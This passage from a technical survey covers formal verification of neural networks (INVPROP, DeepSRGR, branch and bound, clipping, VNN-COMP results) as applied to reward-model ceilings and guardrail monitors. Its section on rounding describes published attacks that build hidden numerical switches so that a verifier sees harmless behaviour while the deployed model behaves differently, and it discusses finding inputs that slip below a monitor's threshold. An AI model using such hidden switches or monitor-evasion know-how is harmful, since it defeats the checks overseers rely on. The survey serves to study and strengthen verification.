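The ranges of z₁ and z₂ have shrunk from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2], so the verifier can draw a lower upper line for each ReLU, 0.8z + 0.4. Substituting both lines gives

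f ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

A violating input would need a reward of at least 2.5 and at most 2.4, so no such input exists. This proves the ceiling of 2.5 but not a ceiling of 2.4, because the calculation uses ranges that hold only where f ≥ 2.5.

The inverse rules gave z₁ ≥ 0.5, which is tighter than the bound of −0.5. The difference comes from the triangle relaxation, which allows a ReLU to have a positive output when z is negative. At z = −0.5, for example, the original upper line allows an output of 0.75. The inverse ReLU rule uses the exact function, so it doesn't allow this. The multiplier works better when many neurons contribute to the output, because it bounds their combined effect instead of assuming that all the other neurons are at their upper limits.

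Albool and Shoukry's method uses both kinds of reasoning. After applying the inverse rules layer by layer, it applies the sum rule once more, to the linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. In the example, f ≤ x₁ + 2 and f ≥ 2.5 give x₁ ≥ 0.5. Combined with x₂ ≥ −1, this gives z₁ ≥ −0.5. The best γ gives the same limit, but this method finds it without searching for γ.

### INVPROP: multipliers in deep networks

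Kotha and colleagues extended the multiplier method to deep ReLU networks in an algorithm called INVPROP. It starts from a linear program. To find the smallest value of a hidden neuron zⱼ among the inputs that satisfy the output condition, one would solve

minimise zⱼ

subject to

- x lies in the input box;
- z = Wa + b in every layer, where a is the output of the layer before;
- z and a lie within the triangle of every unstable neuron;
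- Hy + d ≤ 0 for the network's output y.

The first three lines are the same as in the linear program for forward bounds. The last line is the output condition, where H is a matrix and d is a vector. For a reward model with a ceiling c, this condition reduces to c − r ≤ 0.

Each neuron needs one such program for its lower limit and another for its upper limit, and the verifier has to solve them again whenever other ranges change. This takes too much computation with a conventional solver, so INVPROP uses the program's *dual*, in which each constraint has a multiplier. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Most of the multipliers have a closed formula, so only the slopes α of the lower lines and the multipliers γ ≥ 0 for the output condition remain free.

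For given α and γ, a single backward pass computes the bound. This amounts to ordinary back-substitution for the quantity

zⱼ + γ·(Hy + d)

Kotha and colleagues point out that one can treat this quantity as the output of a larger network, with an extra connection that carries zⱼ directly to the end, so existing bound-propagation software can compute it.

INVPROP uses gradient ascent to find values of α and γ that make the bound as tight as possible. Setting γ = 0 removes the output condition and gives the forward bounds of α-CROWN, so with the same intermediate ranges, the bound at the best γ is never looser than the forward bound.

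A forward bound on a neuron depends only on earlier layers, so one sweep from the first layer to the last is enough. Under an output condition, a neuron's range also depends on the relaxations of later layers, which depend on the ranges of earlier ones. INVPROP therefore sweeps repeatedly from the last hidden layer to the input, tightening the lower and upper limits of every neuron until the bounds on the input stop improving. In a control task that unrolled a network over ten time steps, the repeated sweeps narrowed the hidden ranges by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the final set by four orders of magnitude.

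Kotha and colleagues report that the compute needed to refine every hidden range grows with the square of the network's depth, compared with linear growth for conventional forward verification. With L layers, each sweep needs L groups of bounds, and each group requires a pass through all L layers from output to input. An 80-layer backbone therefore takes 6,400 layer steps per sweep. The linear figure somewhat understates the work in forward methods, because a verifier that runs a separate back-substitution for each hidden layer already takes about L²/2 steps, though only once.

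The number of neurons adds to the computation required. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports that optimising the ranges of hidden neurons takes too much computation to be practical, because these neurons usually outnumber the relevant outputs by several orders of magnitude. It uses linear constraints to trim the ranges with less computation. Kotha and colleagues suggest applying the output condition only to layers near the output.

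### Enclosing the preimage

When the output condition produces no contradiction, it still limits where violations can be. The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce those outputs. For a reward ceiling, the preimage contains every input with a reward of at least c. For a monitor, the preimage of the scores below the threshold contains every input that the monitor lets through.

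Computing a preimage exactly is intractable in general, so INVPROP encloses it instead. It chooses a direction v and finds a lower bound m on v·x over the preimage. The half-space v·x ≥ m then contains the preimage, and so does the intersection of many such half-spaces. Two directions per coordinate give a box. The hidden ranges do not depend on v, so the algorithm computes them once and reuses them for every direction. The resulting set includes every violating input but may also include harmless ones.

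Kotha and colleagues first tested this on a double integrator, a simple moving object with a position and a velocity, steered by a small neural network. They asked which states would take the object into an obstacle within ten steps. They measured looseness by the *approximation ratio*, the volume of the enclosing set divided by that of the true preimage, and estimated both volumes by sampling. INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.46 in 17.9 seconds. The best earlier method, ReBreach-LP, reached 4,021 in 42.9 seconds, even though it split the input region and INVPROP did not. ReBreach-LP does not use the output condition to tighten the hidden ranges, and its bounds grew looser with each further step back.

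The second task used a drone with six state variables, and the methods were compared by the volume of a box around the unsafe positions. ReBreach-LP divided the target into 15,625 parts and produced a volume of 0.064 in 662 seconds. INVPROP produced a volume of 0.0000249 in 214 seconds without dividing the target. The volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, although the paper's text gives 257.

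The test closest to a monitor used an out-of-distribution detector, a classifier that should recognise inputs unlike its training data. It had two ordinary classes and a third output for unfamiliar inputs. Kotha and colleagues computed the preimage of the outputs with

max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂

which contains every input that the detector treats as familiar. If this set extended far beyond the training data, the detector would be accepting inputs it should reject. The maximum is not linear, but max(y₀, y₁) = ReLU(y₀ − y₁) + y₁, so an additional ReLU layer can represent it.

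Using 40 half-spaces, INVPROP reached an approximation ratio of 4.39 in 3.8 seconds. An exact mixed-integer solver with the same number of half-spaces took 1,562 seconds to reach 1.47. Neither could match the preimage exactly, because the preimage is not convex and any intersection of half-spaces is. When the input region was divided into four quadrants and the preimage enclosed separately in each, INVPROP reached 1.14 in 12 seconds. However, the detector had only two inputs, and 40 directions cover a plane well. With thousands of inputs, a box is about the only shape that remains practical to compute, and Kotha and colleagues expect their method to have difficulty with more complicated shapes.

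### Smaller gains on small input regions

The same reasoning can help prove that a classifier keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) did this three years before INVPROP, with a tool called DeepSRGR. The tool first runs DeepPoly. If the proof fails, it adds the negated property to DeepPoly's linear constraints and uses a linear-programming solver to compute new bounds for every input and every unstable neuron. If the linear program has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool runs DeepPoly again with the new bounds.

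In their worked example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the goal is to prove that y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) is larger than y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). DeepPoly gives −0.5 as the lower bound on y₂ − y₁, so the proof fails. Assuming y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 restricts x₁ to [−1, 0] and x₂ to [−1, −⅔], which narrows the range of x₁ − x₂ from [−2, 2] to [−⅓, 1]. Rerunning DeepPoly with these tighter bounds gives a lower bound of 0.25, which contradicts the assumption and completes the proof.

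An image classifier can fail in several ways, one for each wrong class. DeepSRGR rules these out one at a time and uses each success as an extra constraint on the next. A reward ceiling has only one kind of violation, r ≥ c, but another refinement from the paper would carry over to it. The network is continuous and the input box is connected, so if the reward is below c at one point in the box and above c at another, it equals c somewhere in the box. Once the verifier has found one point where the reward is below c, it can therefore assume r = c instead of r ≥ c. The equality also bounds the reward from above, which can narrow the ranges further.

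Kotha and colleagues later added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines optimised bounds with case splitting, and ran the combination on DeepSRGR's benchmark. The benchmark has 50 images to verify for each of four digit classifiers. The table lists the number of proofs and the average running time in seconds. The DeepPoly and DeepSRGR results come from Yang and colleagues, and the rest come from Kotha and colleagues.

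| Hidden layers × neurons | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 14 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 19 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 14 | 25 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

Kotha and colleagues list 31 proofs by DeepSRGR for the 6 × 200 network, but Yang and colleagues' own table has 25. With Yang and colleagues' figure, INVPROP proves more than DeepSRGR on all four networks. The running times come from different hardware.

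DeepSRGR adds 55 proofs to DeepPoly's 72, while INVPROP adds only 5 to α,β-CROWN's 149. Much of this difference comes from the baselines. DeepPoly makes a single pass with fixed lines, so better ranges can help it a lot. α,β-CROWN already tunes its lines and splits difficult cases, and a split that fixes a neuron as active or inactive can supply some of the same information as the output condition.

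More rounds would not have closed the gap for DeepSRGR. Yang and colleagues took the 15 images it had failed to prove on the smallest network and raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20, which proved two of them. Raising it to 50 proved no more. DeepSRGR's advantage over DeepPoly also shrank with depth. The perturbations it certified were about 35% larger than DeepPoly's on a small network with six layers of 20 neurons, but only about 10% larger on the 9 × 200 network.

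The largest test of INVPROP used a version of the object detector YOLO with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. Of 464 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 348 without tightening any hidden ranges. With ordinary tightening, it proved 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes each. Adding the output condition in the last two hidden layers raised this to 54, and nearly all the proofs took less time.

The output condition may help more in the control tasks than in robustness tests because the input regions are much larger. When a verifier encloses a preimage, the input region is the entire valid domain, so the forward ranges provide almost no information and the output condition provides nearly all of it. In the double-integrator task, this condition also confined both outputs to intervals of width 0.5. A robustness test starts from a tiny box, where the forward ranges are already narrow and the condition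 adds much less.

A reward ceiling over a large region of hidden states has features of both cases. The forward ranges would be wide, leaving room to tighten them, but r ≥ c is a single inequality on a network with thousands of inputs. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Constraint solvers and two-sided reachability

Since the inverse rules come from constraint solving, one can also give the whole verification problem to a constraint solver. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, do this with a solver called JET, which runs on graphics processors. JET treats each neuron as a variable with a range and each network operation as a constraint. For x = y + z it updates all three variables:

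x ← x ∩ (y + z),  y ← y ∩ (x − z),  z ← z ∩ (x − y)

The negated property is one of the constraints, so its effects spread backward through the network without a separate algorithm. JET models a ReLU directly as a maximum, without an on-off variable. When the ranges stop shrinking, it halves the widest input range and continues with each half. It also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding errors cannot exclude an actual solution.

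The results so far are weak. Tsao and Talbot tried JET on nine problems from a competition benchmark of networks with a single hidden layer. With five minutes per problem, it found two counterexamples and no proofs. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, reached a verdict on eight of the nine. Tsao and Talbot see two main causes. JET breaks every weighted sum into constraints on three variables, so the number of constraints grows quickly. A head with 4,096 weights would need about 8,000. JET's ranges are also plain intervals, which don't capture dependencies between neurons.

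Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS keeps these dependencies by adding linear bounds to the interval rules. It alternates forward bounding with backward contraction, which provably never removes an input that meets the output condition. INVPROP computes only a set that encloses the preimage, but BernBRS also computes an inner set whose points are all guaranteed to meet the condition. For a reward model, every point in the inner set would violate the ceiling, while the other points in the enclosing set might not.

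BernBRS applies only to networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose bounds are easy to compute. So to handle a language classifier based on TinyBERT, a small transformer, Albool and Shoukry trained a network of this type to imitate it. Their guarantees hold for the imitating network, and they assess its agreement with the original classifier only by experiment.

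For controlled systems, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, propose combining a forward and a backward calculation. The forward calculation starts from the initial states and encloses every state the system can reach in F steps. The backward calculation starts from the unsafe states and encloses every state that could lead to them within B steps. If the two sets do not overlap, the system cannot reach an unsafe state in F + B steps. Each calculation covers only some of the steps, so its bounds should loosen less. The paper describes the method but reports no experiments.

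In a reward model, the forward and backward calculations could meet at the last hidden state. The backward step through a linear head is exact because the hidden states with w·h + b ≥ c form a half-space. The ceiling holds if every state the backbone can produce lies outside that half-space. But checking this with a forward enclosure of those states means maximising w·h + b over the enclosure, so working backward gains nothing at the head. It can help only if the verifier carries the condition further back into the backbone.

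## Splitting and clipping the input region, and whether the verifier can be trusted

When neither forward bounds nor the output condition can settle a property, a verifier can divide the problem into parts. Each part covers fewer inputs, so its bounds are tighter, and the property holds if it holds on every part. The strongest verifiers today all work this way. They are large programs that compute with rounded numbers, so a separate argument is needed to show that their answers are correct.

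### Branch and bound

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with the whole input region. It takes one from the list and computes an upper bound on the reward there. If the bound is below the ceiling, the property holds there and the verifier discards the subproblem. If the verifier finds an input above the ceiling, it stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and puts both halves on the list. Once the list is empty, the property holds for the whole region.

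One way to split the input region is to halve the range of one input. In the two-neuron example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the goal is to prove f < 2.5. Back-substitution over the whole box gave f ≤ 3. After a cut at x₁ = 0, neither neuron can exceed 1 in the left half, so f ≤ 2 there, but the bound in the right half is still 2.67. Cutting the right half at x₁ = 0.5 gives two boxes with bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so all three boxes are now below 2.5 and the proof is complete. If the first cut had been at x₂ = 0, the bound would have been 2.67 in both halves. Because the choice of split matters, verifiers use scoring rules to estimate which one will tighten the bounds most.

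The other way is to split on the state of a ReLU. Three cases settle the example:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so f = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then f = z₁ ≤ 2.
- If both are at least 0, then f = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

These cases prove every ceiling above 2, including 2.1, which took ten rounds to prove with the interval rules. Each split fixes the sign of a ReLU's input, which makes the ReLU stable and also places a condition on the inputs to the network. β-CROWN (2021) gives each such condition a multiplier, as INVPROP does for the output condition.

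ReLU splitting makes a verifier complete, meaning that it finds either a proof or a counterexample in finitely many steps. A network with k unstable ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ combinations of ReLU states. Once every state is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds its exact maximum there.

Input splitting gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, so the search ends if the true maximum lies strictly below the ceiling, but it may never end if the two are equal. The larger problem is that halving each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes, so input splitting suits controllers with a handful of inputs. For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a verifier has to split on neurons instead, or split only the few coordinates that matter most.

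### Why the exact problem is hard

The exponential number of cases reflects the difficulty of the problem, not a weakness of this one algorithm. The 2017 paper on Reluplex showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. Every problem in the large class NP, including logical satisfiability, can be translated into this one, and no known algorithm solves all instances of it in polynomial time.

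The SAT ReLU test set uses the translation. It is part of an annual contest for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each test starts from a formula in which every clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. For v variables and m clauses, the resulting network has v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of m + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs.

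One construction of this size works as follows. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", let t = (1 − x₁) + x₂ + (1 − x₃). When all inputs are 0 or 1, t counts the parts of the clause that are false, so ReLU(t − 2) equals 1 if the whole clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first output is

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of these ReLUs over all clauses)

and it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output rules out values between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so its sum over all variables, y₂, is 0 only for a genuine true-or-false assignment. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was always fast would also solve every satisfiability problem of this form quickly.

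NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out an exact answer for a particular reward model. Four of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave the right answer for all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables. In practice, whether an exact answer is feasible depends on how many cases the verifier has to examine before its bounds become tight enough.

### Clipping away inputs that are already proved safe

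When back-substitution fails to prove a subproblem, it still produces a linear upper bound, f(x) ≤ a·x + d, which proves the property wherever a·x + d is below the ceiling c. An ordinary verifier discards this bound and splits the whole box, including the part it has just proved. *Clip-and-Verify* keeps the bound and uses it to shrink the box, since any violating input must satisfy a·x + d ≥ c.

Write the inequality as g·x + h ≤ 0, with g = −a and h = c − d. Let mⱼ be the smallest value that gⱼxⱼ takes on the current range of input j. For each input i, the new limit is

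(−h − the sum of mⱼ over all j ≠ i) / gᵢ

This is an upper limit on xᵢ if gᵢ > 0 and a lower limit if gᵢ < 0. If gᵢ = 0, the range of xᵢ does not change. The formula is the inverse rule for sums from the previous section, applied to the inputs. For one inequality, a single pass over the inputs gives the smallest box that contains all the remaining points. If an input's lower limit is above its upper limit, the subproblem is proved. The paper calls this procedure *relaxed clipping*.

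In the example, this gives x₁ ≥ 0.5 and removes three quarters of the box. Albool and Shoukry's method finds the same limit. Back-substitution over the rest gives f ≤ 2.4, which proves the ceiling of 2.5 without any split, whereas input splitting also had to bound two other boxes. Tighter ceilings need more rounds of clipping. For a ceiling of 2.2, three rounds raise the lower limit on x₁ to 0.2, 0.74 and 0.98 in turn, and the bound on f falls to 2.57, 2.23 and 2.02.

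A smaller box also tightens the ranges of the hidden neurons. The verifier saved linear bounds on each neuron in an earlier pass, so it only needs to evaluate them over the new box. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where this evaluation takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a fresh pass.

A box loses information when an inequality cuts diagonally across it. Suppose a split has fixed z₂ ≥ 0 in the example, so x₂ ≤ x₁, and another neuron in the layer computes 2x₁ − x₂. x₁ and x₂ can each still take every value from −1 to 1, so the box stays the same. Over the box, the neuron's lower limit is −3, reached only at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. The split rules out that point, and the true minimum under the split is −1.

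*Complete clipping* finds such limits by using the inequality directly. To bound a linear function p·x + q from below over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it computes

the maximum over β ≥ 0 of (p + βg)·x̂ − (the sum of |pⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ over all j) + q + βh

The multiplier β is the only unknown, however many inputs the network has. As β grows, the expression rises and then falls in straight segments, and its slope can change only where some pⱼ + βgⱼ is zero, at β = −pⱼ/gⱼ. The verifier sorts these values and finds the one at which the slope stops being positive, which takes time proportional to n log n for n inputs. For the neuron above, the expression is −|2 − β| − |β − 1|, which equals −3 at β = 0 and reaches its maximum of −1 for every β from 1 to 2.

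With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and holds the others fixed. As with INVPROP, the bound is valid no matter when the search stops. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations. The bounds had similar average errors (0.00085 and 0.0007).

Both kinds of clipping reduce the number of subproblems, but complete clipping takes more work on each. The table gives the results of *Clip-and-Verify* on three benchmarks that use input splitting. The relaxed clipping results are for the variant that splits a box and then clips each half, which removes more than clipping before the split.

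| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 7.15 million subproblems, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

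The largest reduction in subproblems was 96%, on lsnc, but the running time there fell by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took much longer than no clipping. The times without clipping may come from a competition run on other hardware, so the subproblem counts are the safer comparison. The number of proved properties rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed at 40 on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys.

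Clipping made more difference on harder problems. In two tasks, the verifier had to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, it solved neither within three days. With complete clipping, it solved the smaller task in 22 hours after processing 1.1 billion subproblems, and the larger one in 29 hours after processing 1.5 billion. With relaxed clipping, it needed 58 hours for the smaller task and ran out of time on the larger one.

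### Cutting planes learned during the search

A proved subproblem can also help with other parts of the search. Give each ReLU a variable s that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. No violating input has this combination, so every violating input satisfies

s₁ + s₂ + (1 − s₃) ≤ 2

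This inequality is a *cutting plane*. The verifier adds it to the linear relaxation, where each s can take any value between 0 and 1. This can tighten the bounds in every other branch. BICCOS, a method from 2024, derives such cutting planes from finished subproblems. It also looks for neurons whose states the proof did not need to fix. If the proof works without fixing neuron 2, the stronger inequality s₁ + (1 − s₃) ≤ 1 holds, which excludes twice as many combinations.

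The two-neuron example has such a redundant state. Suppose the verifier splits on z₂ first and then proves the case with z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0. The proof uses only ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2, which is true for either sign of z₂, so no violating input has z₁ ≤ 0. The verifier can then drop that case from the other branch too. Satisfiability solvers have long learned from failed branches in this way, and the verifier NeuralSAT is built on the same idea.

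Clipping and cutting planes complement each other. The next table shows how many properties *Clip-and-Verify* reports as proved on four sets of image classifiers, using ReLU splitting. The last column is the most any sound verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
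| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Across the four sets, clipping adds 17 proofs to β-CROWN's 334 and 19 to BICCOS's 347. BICCOS with clipping leaves 60 of the 426 properties open, 37 of them on cifar100.

### What verifiers can currently solve

α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Clipping was among its additions for 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In July 2026 it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A selection of its results shows which networks are within reach:

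| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Small sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected controller | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | Two or three attention layers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
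| TinyImageNet | Residual image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of whether the verifier can decide its properties. The verifier proved all 18 properties of VGG16, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 properties of the vision transformers undecided, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU, and branching on it needs separate methods. Difficulty also depends on how a network implements its function. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

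SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, tries to verify properties without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It proved 120 malware-classifier properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 to α,β-CROWN's 139, and on safeNLP it proved 161 to α,β-CROWN's 418. Splitting therefore made almost no difference for the malware classifiers, but most of the proofs on ACAS Xu and safeNLP depended on it.

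Of these benchmarks, safeNLP is the closest to a monitoring classifier. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into vectors of 30 numbers, and the input region is the smallest box that contains those vectors. The property is that a network with 128 hidden neurons gives every point in the box the same class. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases, and the property was false in 61% of them, even though the networks had been trained to resist attacks within such boxes. Some of the counterexamples may match no actual sentence, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the vectors.

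The 2026 competition also introduced a new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, that can express properties involving several evaluations of one network. A preference order between two responses is one such property, because it compares two outputs of the same reward model.

### Faults in the verifier

A sound method can still produce a false proof if its implementation has a bug. The competition usually has no list of correct answers to check against. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

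The vision-transformer results show how little such a test can reveal. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, reported 123. ACT may have a much better method for these networks. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On two other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong.

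SoundnessBench partly closes this gap with planted counterexamples designed to escape standard attacks. SuperSimple, which uses such an attack, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, gave 14 proofs and got one of the 60 problems wrong. PyRAT and CORA also gave 14 proofs each, with no recorded errors, but PyRAT found only 7 counterexamples and CORA found none. NeuralSAT received a penalty for eight of its answers.

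Across the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes some of them to a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples.

Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no incorrect results on the 3,108 problems it decided. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. The test results are good evidence that it is reliable, but a user who needs to rely on a particular proof from such a program would want to check that proof itself.

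### Rounding in the deployed model

Even a correct proof may not apply to the model in use. Verifiers analyze a network that computes with real numbers, while a deployed model rounds after nearly every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1.

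Three published attacks exploit such differences:

- In 2021, Jia and Rinard found inputs that broke robustness claims made by a complete verifier. Their attack depends on a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network.
- In the same year, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside a verifier's mixed-integer solver, so that it missed violations in a specially built network.
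- Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently when the precision or the order of operations changes. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly.

The last attack needs no special input. An attacker can build a sum like 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ into the network and use its result as a switch. The result is 1 with real numbers, so a verifier checks only the harmless behaviour, but it is 0 on the target machine, where the network can do something entirely different. A reward model from an untrusted supplier could hide a high-scoring response this way. Accidental differences are usually much smaller, but Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reordering additions was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

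Deployed models don't have one fixed order of operations. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, including parallel sums, merged operations and scheduling changes. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different rewards on different runs.

The usual remedy is *outward rounding*, which JET does by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. This gives sound bounds on the real-valued network, but not on every deployed version. Suppose the verifier adds 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in that order. Every step is exact, so its range is [1, 1]. A deployed model that adds the 1 before subtracting 2⁵³ outputs 0, which is outside that range. Using more digits in the verifier would not help, because the rounding error occurs in the deployed model.

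A margin can cover every order of operations. If rounding changes the reward by at most δ, then a proof that the real-valued reward stays below c − δ also keeps the deployed reward below c. For a linear head that adds n products, standard error analysis gives, for any order,

δ ≤ n · u · (|w₁h₁| + … + |wₙhₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. With 4,096 products in single precision, n·u is about 0.00024, a small price for most thresholds. If the model kept the running sum in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, n·u would be 16 and the margin would be useless. Graphics processors commonly keep such sums in single precision. Rounding in the backbone changes the hidden state h before it reaches the head, but a certificate for a region of hidden states still applies as long as the deployed h falls inside that region.

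For a whole network, the margins have to pass through every layer, and they grow as they do. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed network takes far more computation than bounding the real-valued one. They point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, as an alternative with bounded rounding error. According to *TAO*, developers can also remove the variation between runs by using operations with reproducible results, but this slows the system and takes engineering work.

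The same difficulty arises in judging counterexamples at the competition. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output then misses the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict very close to the limit may still depend on the environment.

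### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the model on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too by recording the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that combine the known inequalities into the final bound. In the third case of the two-neuron example, f = 2x₁, and multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives f ≤ 2. In the first case, the upper line for the remaining ReLU gives f ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1. Adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 to half of −x₂ ≤ 1 gives ½x₁ − ½x₂ ≤ 1, so again f ≤ 2.

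A checker has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the inequalities add up to the claimed bound. It can ignore how the verifier chose its splits and multipliers, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. The checker can therefore be a short program that uses exact fractions, and it would reject a false proof caused by a bug in the verifier's search or GPU code.

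The main obstacle to producing a complete proof record is its size. A record for the larger quadrotor proof would contain more than a billion subproblems, and every cutting plane or clipped box would need its own justification. Methods that reduce the number of subproblems also shorten the proofs. Research on producing such records goes back to at least 2022, but the competition doesn't yet require them, and Ladner and colleagues name this requirement as a longer-term goal. Even a fully checked proof applies to the real-valued network, so a ceiling on the deployed reward must still include the rounding margin.

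## Exact bounds for the linear head of a monitoring classifier

A verifier can bound a linear head without relaxation, output conditions or splitting, because one pass through the weights gives the exact lowest score over a box of hidden states. The hard part is choosing a box that represents harmful text, and Kezins and colleagues' results on three guardrail classifiers depend mostly on that choice.

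### The worst corner of a box

Suppose each coordinate hᵢ of the hidden state lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The logit w·h + b is a single linear layer, so the interval rule for forward bounds is exact. It sets each coordinate to lᵢ if its weight is positive and to uᵢ if its weight is negative:

lowest logit = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Because the sigmoid is increasing, the lowest score over the box is the sigmoid of the lowest logit. If that score exceeds τ, the monitor flags every point in the box. Otherwise, the corner with the lowest score is a counterexample. The running time is proportional to the number of weights.

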